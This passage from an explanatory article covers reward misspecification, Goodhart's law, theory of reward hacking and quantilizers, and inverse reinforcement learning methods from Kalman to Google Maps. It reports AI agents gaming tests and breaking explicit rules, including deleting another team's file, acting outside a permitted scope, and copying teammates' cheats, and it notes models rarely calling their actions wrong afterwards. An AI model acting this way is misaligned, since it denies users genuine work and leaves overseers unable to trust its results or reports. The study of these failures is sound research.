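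Their first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to improve an attribute that the objective includes.

The main theorem concerns how bad this gets. Pick any level of utility, however low. Optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes people's utility below that level if two conditions hold:

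- Going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. (Formally, the feasible states worth at least a given amount form a compact set, whatever the amount.)
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Diminishing returns like the council's are a typical way to meet the first condition. If that condition fails, a system can pursue some incomplete proxies forever without keeping utility below the chosen level.

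The theorem does not specify how long "eventually" is, and a system that stops early may do only good. The paper's example of a social media feed shows why the second condition also matters. The feed's designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of the four values may add up to at most 100. The best feed sets each to 5, for a total of 20. A proxy that counts only the first two leads to about 7.1 for each of them and zero for the others, for a total of 14.1. The loss is limited to about 30 per cent because, in this example, negative values also count towards the limit of 100, so the system has no reason to push anything below zero.

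Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also studied two remedies. One is to forbid the system from changing anything its proxy omits. Every gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but the system has to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed. The other is to keep revising the proxy. At each revision, people name the attributes that currently give the most benefit per unit of resource. For the council, this benefit is 1/a for roads and 1/b for parks. At a = 3, roads give 1/3 and parks give 1/7, so the council names roads. At a = 5, the two benefits are equal, and the council stops because it has reached the best budget.

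This second remedy works only if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. The speed condition is a mathematical form of Wiener's worry about late correction. If the system might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, the only safe policy in the model is to switch it off at once.

### Which proxies are safe?

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. Goodhart's law now commonly refers to the broader idea that any measure tends to stop working when it becomes a target. For instance, universities have rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and climb the rankings.

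David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant listed four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. When a measure is noisy, choosing the highest score partly selects for luck. The measure may also stop tracking the goal at extreme scores. It may be correlated with the goal without causing it, so that raising the measure doesn't advance the goal. Finally, people with different aims may deliberately game the measure.

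Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define when a proxy reward can be hacked. They call a proxy and the true reward hackable if the two functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a separate reward for each room.

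| True rewards (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy rewards | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone beats the other two rooms |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: attic and bedroom beat the kitchen alone |

Roughly, a designer can leave details out as long as all of them together matter no more than any single detail that stays in.

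Even the safe rows rest on the assumption that the robot either always cleans a room or never does. If it can also clean a room some of the time, the first row's proxy ranks a worse policy above a better one. Cleaning only the attic, on half the days, scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true objective, while cleaning only the kitchen, every day, scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true objective.

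Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy raises the proxy return while lowering the true return. They prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives all policies the same score. This is because expected return is a sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. Randomising lets a policy shift those frequencies by small amounts, and outside the two exceptions, at least one such shift raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

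This standard is strict, because a proxy fails if it ranks any two policies in the wrong order, even if the difference is trivial and no training process would ever move from one to the other. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee for imperfect proxies, which is a much weaker conclusion than that they all lead to bad outcomes. For any finite set of policies, some useful unhackable proxies exist. Still, Skalse and colleagues conclude that reward functions learned from people, including those inferred from demonstrations, may serve better as aids to learning than as specifications to optimise.

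### Nine wrong rewards in four simulators

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) was an early systematic test of how often an imperfect proxy does harm in practice. The researchers built nine faulty reward functions for four simulators: motorway traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. Some gave the right items the wrong weights, some measured a concept in the wrong way, and some measured the right thing over too small an area. The researchers trained neural networks on each proxy, varied the number of parameters by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand, and scored the results on the true reward.

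| Simulator | Fault in the proxy | Kind of error | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalty too small | Weight | No |
| Traffic | Lane-change penalty too small | Weight | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Concept | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| Pandemic | Health cost too small | Weight | No |
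| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Concept | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weight | No |
| Riverraid | Survival without shooting replaces game score | Concept | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Concept | Yes |

Only one of the four weighting errors did harm, compared with four of the five other errors. That fits the council's arithmetic, although nine hand-made examples can't establish a rule. Errors marked "no" may still do harm with more training. In Riverraid, training for longer on the reward that underweighted smooth movement eventually lowered the true reward.

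True reward can fall suddenly as networks get larger. In one traffic task, a few computer-controlled cars had to join a motorway full of human drivers, and the proxy was the average speed of all cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road. This kept motorway traffic flowing freely and raised the average speed, but it left the passengers on the slip road stuck and made the average commute much longer. An engineer who plotted true reward against network size for the smaller networks would have had no warning of this fall.

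In the insulin task, larger networks lowered the patient's risk but used more insulin, and they counted as failures because the true reward was cost. At the prices in the study, one emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin. A patient who can afford the insulin might well prefer the larger network.

Pan and colleagues also checked whether the proxies were simply bad ones, and found that in most cases proxy and true reward had a strong positive correlation across recorded runs, even where hacking occurred. The correlation was usually lower after training than near its start. A designer who finds that a proxy tracks the goal in ordinary behaviour has therefore learned little about the behaviour that optimisation will produce.

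To catch failures caused by a slightly wrong objective, researchers compared each new policy with a trusted one that people had checked. Every detector they tested did only slightly better than guessing, or worse than guessing, on at least one task.

### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

If a proxy is reliable only near ordinary behaviour, a system could stay near that behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses this idea to define reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations the base policy produces, and a policy optimised for the proxy is hacking if it earns less true reward than the base policy. If the council's base policy is to spend 3 on roads, a budget of 6 is wasteful but isn't hacking, while anything above 7 is. Under the definition of Skalse and colleagues, ranking 6 above 5 is enough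 to make the proxy hackable.

A designer can sometimes meet the looser standard. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this standard and proves that, under the paper's assumptions, the repaired reward functions aren't hackable relative to a reference policy.

Another approach limits how hard the system optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several such proposals, including the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016. A quantilizer takes the actions a trusted policy might take, keeps those that score best on the proxy, for example the top tenth, and picks one at random. With that cutoff, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as under the trusted policy, so the expected harm is at most ten times as high. A disaster that the trusted policy causes once in a million runs happens at most once in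 100,000.

Suppose the council's past road budgets were spread evenly between 2 and 6, which gives an average true value of 3.11. The top tenth by the proxy lies between 5.6 and 6 and averages 3.19 in true value. The quantilizer therefore does slightly better than the council did, while full optimisation would close the parks. However, the quantilizer can never find a very good plan that the trusted policy would almost never have tried.

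### Cheating rates in current models

Companies now use language models as agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, and part of the models' training rewards them for completing tasks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety company Gray Swan, measures how often such agents cheat on ordinary jobs. It covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives rates for more of the models.

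| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance, but the gaps between neighbouring places may be. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

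The rates describe behaviour but don't establish its cause. In one scenario, an agent whose task was to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. This resembles the council's software, with disk space in place of roads and colleagues' work in place of parks. But an agent with a good objective would have done the same thing if it had failed to check who owned the file. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require training the same model on two different objectives and comparing the results.

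### Do better models simply understand what was meant?

The cars on the slip road could not understand what a commute was, but a modern language model can read a request and usually explain what the person wanted, so the problem may fade as models improve. Gray Swan's figures offer some support for this. Claude Opus 5.5 cheats less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and Google's Gemini 4 models all cheat far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

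Better understanding should also help with many everyday complaints. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. An automatic classifier labelled 43.4 per cent of them as overeagerness and only 6.0 per cent as reward hacking. An overeager agent does more than its user asked, and may well have misread the request. Nobody has verified the reports, though, and reward hacking may be underreported because users are less likely to notice a cheat than an unwanted edit.

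Cheating is different, because a model can understand a rule and break it anyway. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from cybersecurity tests of five models by OpenAI and Anthropic. It counted a run as cheating if the model left the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. All five models cheated, though nobody had prompted them to. The rates ranged from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). The newer GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 60, but the difference could be due to chance.

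The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when the testers asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time.

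AISI treats its rates as lower bounds, because the language model that searched the transcripts for cheating may have missed some. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly warns that the figures from its own search of agents' transcripts show what the tool detected and aren't an absolute measure of any model. But missed cases would only strengthen the point about understanding. AISI thinks cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model, not on capability alone. If so, the newest models' lower rates are due to better training, and a more capable model with worse training could cheat more.

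An agent's surroundings can also affect how often it cheats. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent did. On a new problem, 70 per cent of the agents with that experience cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record.

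Seeing a teammate's work changes neither a model's training nor its ability to understand a request, so neither can explain the jump by itself. Vaid also showed agents the same cheat labelled as rejected, and most still copied it. That makes it harder to defend the agents' understanding by arguing that they reasonably took an accepted cheat as evidence of what the people in charge want.

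## How can an objective be inferred from an expert's behaviour?

Someone who drives well may be unable to state the right trade-off between speed and safety. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) say that they can drive but doubt that they could write down a reward function for driving well. People teach teenagers to drive by showing them, and an engineer can do the same with a machine by looking for a reward function that explains an expert's demonstrations.

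Every inverse method needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how an expert's rewards produce the expert's actions. This model determines which rewards count as an explanation of the behaviour, so a wrong model can lead the method to infer the wrong rewards. The strictest model assumes that experts always take the best action. Looser models allow for mistakes, or for responses to things the observer can't see.

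### The controller in reverse

Engineers normally choose a cost and derive the best controller for it. In 1964 the engineer Rudolf Kalman reversed the problem by asking which linear controllers are optimal for some cost. This began the field of inverse optimal control. The robot that steers back to its line shows how the method works.

For known weights q on the error and r on the correction, the robot's best rule was u = −Kx, with K = p/(p + r) and p² − qp − qr = 0. Now suppose an observer sees an expert steer by u = −Kx but doesn't know the weights. Rearranging the first equation gives p = rK/(1 − K), and rearranging the second gives q = p²/(p + r). Together they give

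q/r = K²/(1 − K)

Each value of K between 0 and 1, the fraction of the error removed at each step, corresponds to exactly one ratio of weights, q/r. An expert who removes half the error at each step has q/r = 0.5, and one who removes 90 per cent has q/r = 8.1. An observer can recover only this ratio, because the best rule depends on nothing else.

Some controllers work but aren't optimal for any positive weights. With K = 1.5, a robot 10 centimetres to the left of its line moves 15 centimetres, ends up 5 centimetres to the right, then 2.5 to the left, and so on. The error shrinks at every step, as it does for any K between 1 and 2. But the formula gives q/r = −4.5, and a negative weight would mean that the expert prefers either more error or more effort. K = 0.5 leaves errors of the same size (5, 2.5 and so on) while moving the robot only a third as far, so it is better than K = 1.5 under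 any positive weights. An observer who sees an expert use K = 1.5 can conclude that either the assumed form of the cost function is wrong or the expert isn't optimising.

With many states and controls, the weights and K become matrices and the conditions are harder to state. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) list them in *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* for machines that act continuously until a deadline. Roughly, there must be a full set of control combinations for which the controller responds to being pushed off course by one combination with the same combination in reverse, or not at all. Most earlier studies fixed the penalty on effort in advance, which settles the scale but also assumes how heavily each motor's effort is penalised compared with the others. Cao and colleagues work out when an observer can recover those relative penalties too.

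### Bus engines and car taxes

Economists studied this problem independently. In 1987 John Rust examined how the maintenance superintendent of a bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace engines. Rust used the replacement records to estimate how the superintendent weighed the immediate expense of a new engine against the higher cost of maintaining an old one.

Strict optimality doesn't fit such data, because a superintendent who always made the best choice for a given mileage would always make the same one. The real superintendent sometimes replaced one engine and kept another at a similar mileage. Rust assumed that he knew something about each bus that the records left out. In the model, each action's value therefore includes a random term that the decision-maker sees and the observer doesn't. If these terms follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail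 on the right), the probability of action a in state s has a simple form:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/σ)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then continuing well, the sum runs over all available actions b, and σ measures the size of the unseen terms. Suppose the superintendent keeps nine out of ten engines at some mileage. Keeping is then nine times as likely as replacing, so keeping the engine is worth σ × ln 9, or about 2.2σ, more than replacing it.

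Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that finding the costs behind these values takes two loops. The outer loop proposes a set of costs. The inner loop solves the Bellman equation for those costs, which gives a probability for every decision in the records. The outer loop then adjusts the costs to make the recorded decisions more probable. Solving the equation at every adjustment is slow. In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid most of that work by first estimating the choice probabilities directly from the data.

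Economists infer people's preferences to predict how they would behave under conditions that have never occurred. Denmark, for example, has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, so its history offers little evidence about what a low tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated a model of Danish car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then solved it again with other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on cars and a higher one on petrol could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

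### Rewards that make the expert right

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) began the machine-learning version by describing every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. Take a robot on two squares, A and B, that always goes to B and stays there. It earns R_A for each step on A and R_B for each step on B, with a discount factor of 0.9. Starting on B is worth 10R_B, and starting on A is worth R_A + 9R_B. From either square, the robot could choose A instead of B, so the policy is optimal whenever 10R_B is at least R_A + 9R_B, which simplifies to R_B ≥ R_A.

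The general condition makes the same comparison for every state and action at once:

(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

R lists the reward in each state, P* holds the transition probabilities under the expert's actions, Pₐ holds those under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP*)⁻¹R gives the value of each state if the expert's policy continues from there. The condition requires the expert's action to lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those reached by any other action.

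A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition for any policy. Ng and Russell therefore look for rewards under which the expert's actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Multiplying all rewards by ten would make any margin ten times wider, so the method caps the size of each reward. It also subtracts a penalty that favours zero rewards in most states, as the slides from Brown University show. If rewards on the two squares must lie between −1 and 1 and the penalty is small, the method assigns −1 to A and 1 to B.

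The robot's behaviour supports those two numbers no more than it supports, say, 0 and 0.3. The margin and the penalty are ways of choosing among rewards that explain the behaviour equally well. The condition is also sensitive to mistakes. If the robot stayed on A once by mistake, the condition, taken literally, would imply that A is at least as good as B.

### Matching the expert without knowing the weights

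Someone who only wants good behaviour may not need the expert's actual rewards. Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or distance from the car in front. For any policy, they add up each feature over a run, with the usual discounting, and average over many runs. The resulting list of numbers, one per feature, is the policy's feature expectations, written μ. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the expected return is the same weighted sum of the feature expectations:

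expected return = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + … + wₖμₖ

Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore earn the same return under any weights, including the expert's unknown ones.

Suppose an expert's trips average 12 minutes on motorways and 4 lane changes, after discounting. One policy averages 16 minutes and 2 changes, and another averages 8 minutes and 6 changes. Neither matches the expert, but choosing between them by coin toss before each trip produces the expert's averages. The mixture therefore earns the same average reward as the expert, whether the expert likes or dislikes motorways, although no single trip need resemble one of the expert's.

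The algorithm builds such a mixture as follows:

1. Start with any policy and measure its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy collected so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is smaller than a chosen tolerance, stop.
4. Otherwise, train the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

When the loop stops, some mixture of the collected policies has a return within the tolerance of the expert's. This guarantee doesn't depend on the weights from the last round, which may be quite unlike the expert's.

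Abbeel and Ng also prove a formula for how many demonstrations are enough. Their test world is a grid of 16,384 squares with 64 features and a discount factor of 0.99. For this grid, the formula gives about 100,000 demonstrations to come within a tenth of the largest possible return with 95 per cent confidence. This worst-case figure depends on the number of features but not on the number of squares.

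The list of features matters more than the number of demonstrations. If the expert also avoids streets with schools but nobody listed schools as a feature, the mixture of policies can match the expert on every listed feature and still take those streets. The demonstrations show the expert avoiding schools, but the method discards whatever the features don't measure. Abbeel and Ng's proof covers this case only when the missing part of the reward is small, and then the loss is small too.

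### Weighing rewards by probability

In 2007, Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which assigns probabilities to an expert's possible reward functions and to the expert's next actions. Each candidate reward function starts with a prior probability. The method multiplies this by the probability that an expert with those rewards would have acted as the real one did, then rescales the results to add up to 1. It assumes that the expert is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. The expert is therefore more likely to choose better actions but is not certain to do so.

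Suppose a driver can take a motorway or a back road, and an observer considers two explanations equally likely at first. Under the first, the driver cares only about time, and the motorway is worth 2 units more than the back road. Under the second, the driver dislikes motorways, and the motorway is worth 1 unit less. The chance of choosing the motorway is 88 per cent under the first explanation and 27 per cent under the second. After three motorway trips, the probability of the first explanation is 97 per cent. If the driver then takes the back road once, that probability falls to 85 per cent. If the observer had assumed that the driver always takes the better road, that one trip would have ruled out the first explanation.

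Real problems have infinitely many candidate rewards, so the algorithm samples them in proportion to their probability. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir showed that the margin method finds the most probable reward function under a prior that favours rewards of zero.

### Maximum entropy

Many different mixtures of policies can match an expert's features, and Abbeel and Ng's method gives no reason to prefer one as a description of the expert. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled the choice with a principle from statistical physics. Among all the probability distributions over paths that match the expert's average features, they take the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that spreads probability as evenly as the match allows. The answer always has the same form:

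P(path) = exp(θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + …) / Z

Here f₁, f₂ and so on are the feature counts of the path, the θs are reward weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

The method adjusts the weights step by step towards those that make the demonstrations most probable. The slope (gradient) for each weight is the expert's average count of that feature minus the model's average count. If the expert makes fewer left turns than the model, the method lowers the weight on left turns.

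For example, a driver has two routes home, one with no left turns and one with two. The driver takes the route with two left turns on one trip in five, which averages 0.4 left turns per trip. With a weight of zero on left turns, the model gives each route an even chance and averages 1 left turn per trip. The table shows what happens when each round adds the difference, the driver's average minus the model's, to the weight.

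| Round | Weight on a left turn | Model's average | Expert's average minus model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.60 |
| 2 | −0.60 | 0.46 | −0.06 |
| 3 | −0.66 | 0.42 | −0.02 |
| Limit | −0.69 | 0.40 | 0 |

A city has too many routes to list, so the method computes the model's average counts in two passes. The backward pass starts at the destination. For each road segment, it adds up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to continue, and these sums give the probability of each turn. The forward pass starts at the origin and uses the turn probabilities to calculate the expected number of visits to each segment. Multiplying the visits by the segments' features gives the model's average counts. The method then subtracts these from the expert's, adjusts the weights and repeats both passes.

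A route's probability can depend on whether the model has the driver choose a whole route or choose turn by turn. Suppose three routes are equally good, and two of them share their first road. The maximum entropy model, which chooses among whole routes, gives each a probability of one third. In the turn-by-turn model that Ramachandran and Amir use, the driver at the first junction sees two equally good roads, so the route with its own first road gets a half and the other two get a quarter each.

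The first version of the method counted randomness in the results of actions towards the entropy, which made the modelled expert too willing to take risks. Ziebart and colleagues corrected this in 2010 by counting only the randomness in the expert's choices. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the corrected version the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning.

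It is also equivalent to Rust's model. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the same rewards give the same probability to every sequence of states and actions when the two models use matching scales. An economist would say that the superintendent who replaces an engine early has a good reason that the records omit, whereas in the machine-learning version he chose partly at random. The two accounts differ on whether he made a mistake, but no amount of maintenance records could show which is true.

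### Twenty-five taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues tested maximum entropy on the routes of 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh. GPS devices recorded more than 100,000 miles of driving over 12 weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, and the researchers used 22 features to describe a route by the miles driven on each type of road and the number of each type of turn. They discarded trips that were very short, circular or noisy, then trained the model on a fifth of the rest and tested it on the other 7,403. Given the start and end of each test trip, the model had to predict the route.

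| Method | Average share of distance matched | Trips with at least 90% of distance matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Margin method | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Turn-by-turn choice model | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The 78.8 per cent is the average overlap between the predicted and actual routes. Rawat and Rust say the model correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of paths, but even by the looser 90 per cent standard it got only 53 per cent of trips right. Predicting that drivers take the fastest route is a strong baseline, and learning their preferences added about 6 points of overlap. Most of that gain did not depend on the choice of model, since the turn-by-turn model also captured over 5 of the 6 points.

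The weights described the 25 drivers as a group and had uses beyond choosing routes. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used data from the same study to predict a driver's next turn, and to predict the destination from the first part of a trip.

### Plates, almonds and a two-legged ant

The two-pass loop needs a complete model of how the world responds to actions, and it solves the whole planning problem again after every change to the weights. This is feasible for a road map but not for a robot arm lowering a plate into a rack. Someone also has to supply the features.

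*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) removed these requirements. A neural network computes the cost directly from measurements such as the gripper's position and speed. To estimate the model's side of the gradient, the robot tries its current policy a few times, and the method averages over those attempts. Since the policy produces some movements more often than the cost function implies it should, the method weights each attempt by exp(−cost) divided by the probability that the policy would produce it. The method then improves the policy slightly under the new cost, instead of solving for the best one, and repeats. As the policy improves, it produces more low-cost movements, which matter most for the estimate.

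The researchers gave 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task by moving the robot's arm themselves. The robot then placed a plate in a rack successfully every time, while an earlier sampling method never succeeded. It succeeded at pouring almonds from one cup into another 85 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for the earlier method. With a simpler cost function in place of the neural network, it never succeeded at pouring. The team had also tried writing a cost function for the plate task by hand, but the robot moved so aggressively that it cracked a plate.

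Adversarial methods replace the average with a contest. A classifier learns to distinguish the expert's steps from those of the current policy, and the policy then trains to produce steps that the classifier takes for the expert's. In the best-known version, generative adversarial imitation learning, the classifier's score depends on the world in which training took place, so it is a poor guide anywhere else. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL, which Justin Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018, tries to separate the reward from its surroundings. It builds the classifier around a score with two parts:

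f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The terms with h have the form of potential-based shaping, so they don't affect which policy is best. They are meant to absorb whatever depends on the training environment, so that g can serve as the reward in other environments.

Fu and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged ant, disabling two of its legs after training. The policy from the ordinary adversarial method failed completely, while an ant trained afresh on the AIRL reward developed a new crawling gait. AIRL is mathematically guaranteed to recover the reward, up to a constant, only when actions have deterministic outcomes and the reward depends only on the state.

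### Why not just copy the actions?

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to copy the expert's actions, without using rewards. It treats the action the expert took in each state as the right answer for that state. It needs no planning or model of the world, and it does not assume that the expert is optimising anything.

When a system learns by copying an expert's actions, small errors accumulate. Suppose the copied policy has a 1 per cent chance of a mistake at each step, and a mistake takes it somewhere the expert never went. The policy has no examples to follow there, so in the worst case it stays wrong for the rest of the run. Over 100 steps, it would then spend an average of 37 off course, compared with 1 if it could recover immediately. In general, the worst-case loss grows with the square of the length of the run. In one remedy, called DAgger, the expert is asked what to do in the states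 the learner reaches, but the expert must be available during training.

A reward function still applies in states that no demonstration covers, because a planner can use it to work out what to do there. It can also serve many goals, whereas a copied policy holds only for the goal the expert was pursuing. For example, copying drivers' turns requires a different rule for every destination, because a turn that leads to the airport can be wrong for the hospital. Drivers dislike narrow, winding roads on the way to either place, so a reward function that captures this dislike can help plan both routes.

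The best evidence for this advantage comes from economics. Rawat and Rust cite two field experiments in which researchers estimated people's preferences from the control group alone and then accurately predicted how the treatment group would change its behaviour. A model that only copied the control group would have predicted no change.

The advantage isn't automatic, however. When Finn and colleagues moved the target cup and trained a new policy from scratch on the cost function their robot had learned for pouring almonds, the robot succeeded only 34 per cent of the time. The 85 per cent came from continuing to adjust the cost function while the robot practised with the cup in its new position. For the hardest tasks, the researchers suggest keeping the policy and discarding the cost function, which was reliable only near the positions shown in the thirty demonstrations.

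### Google Maps

The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning is in Google Maps, where there are too many destinations for copying people's routes to be practical. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) treats the world's roads as a decision process with 200 million states. The training data were 110 million trips by people using the app's navigation. Once the method has learned a reward for every road segment, Google can store the rewards and use an ordinary route-finding algorithm to answer each request.

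The model has 360 million parameters. Nearly all of them are separate adjustments for individual road segments, and a neural network supplies the rest of the reward from features such as travel time and road type. To keep the computation manageable, a new algorithm considers every way to continue for the first few steps away from a demonstrated route, as maximum entropy does, and only the single best route after that. Switching after 10 steps gave the best accuracy and made training 70 per cent faster than with maximum entropy.

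The main measure is the share of trips on which the suggested route exactly matches the one the traveller took. For driving worldwide, it rose from 42.8 per cent under Google's hand-tuned penalties to 49.6 per cent, a relative gain of about 16 per cent. Barnes (2023) reports a global improvement of 16 to 24 per cent in the announcement *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*. The upper figure is for scooters and other two-wheelers, and comes from nine test cities because worldwide data weren't available. An exact match is also a demanding standard that can make a modest change look large. The average overlap between suggested and actual driving routes rose only from 69 to 72 per cent.

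The table gives the share of driving routes in the nine cities that were matched exactly, first with a simple weighted sum of features and then with the neural network and segment adjustments.

| Method | Weighted sum | Network and segment adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | – |
| Margin method | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| Bayesian | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 50.1% |
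| New algorithm | 45.5% | 50.3% |

With the full model, the last three methods are within half a point of one another. Giving each road its own reward added nearly 5 points to each of the three, far more than the differences between them.

Those adjustments don't always represent preferences. Google had marked one road in Nottingham as private because of a gate that is almost never closed, so the old system sent drivers on a long detour. Many drivers used the road anyway, and the model gave it a large positive reward. This corrected the route, but the reward compensates for an error in the map rather than representing a preference for gated roads. The trips themselves can also be misleading evidence of preferences, because people using navigation see a suggested route, and some presumably follow it whatever they would have preferred. Their trips then record the old system's choices as well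 as their own.

### What does an arm minimise?

Most people don't know what quantity their movements minimise, if any. Researchers at first proposed candidates by hand. In 1984 Neville Hogan suggested that primate limb movements minimise jerk, and in 1989 Yoji Uno and colleagues suggested that human arm movements minimise changes in the joints' turning forces. Both rules fit recorded movements well, so it is hard to choose between them.

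Researchers can instead estimate a mixture of costs with inverse optimal control. An outer loop sets weights for several candidate costs, an inner loop computes the best movement under those weights, and the outer loop adjusts them to bring this movement closer to the recorded one. Rust used the same two loops for bus engines. In 2011, Bastien Berret and colleagues applied them to people who could choose where on a target to reach. A combination of two costs, one for mechanical effort and one for sudden changes in joint speed, reproduced the average movements better than any single cost.

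A close fit doesn't show that the weights are right. Suppose someone removes about 90 per cent of an error with each correction, but we can only measure the figure as somewhere between 85 and 95 per cent. From 10 centimetres out, one correction would leave an error of 1.5 centimetres at the low extreme and 0.5 at the high one, a difference that a slight tremor could hide. But the steering formula gives a q/r of 4.8 at the low extreme and 18 at the high one, so the estimated weight on error relative to effort is uncertain by a factor of nearly four.

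A more direct test of reliability is to choose a cost function, generate artificial movements from it and check whether the method recovers it. Finn and colleagues ran this kind of test on a simulated moving point. Their method reproduced the true distribution of movements only when it included both weights on the attempts and an entropy term. Dropping the weights, as some earlier work had recommended, produced poor cost functions.

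Even perfect measurements may not be enough to infer an objective. Cao and colleagues prove that, when the other costs are known, an observer can recover the cost of each control only if the controls vary independently during the movement. If two muscles always pull in the same proportion, the observer can't tell from a recording how much of the effort cost to attribute to each.

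## How much does behaviour reveal about the objective behind it?

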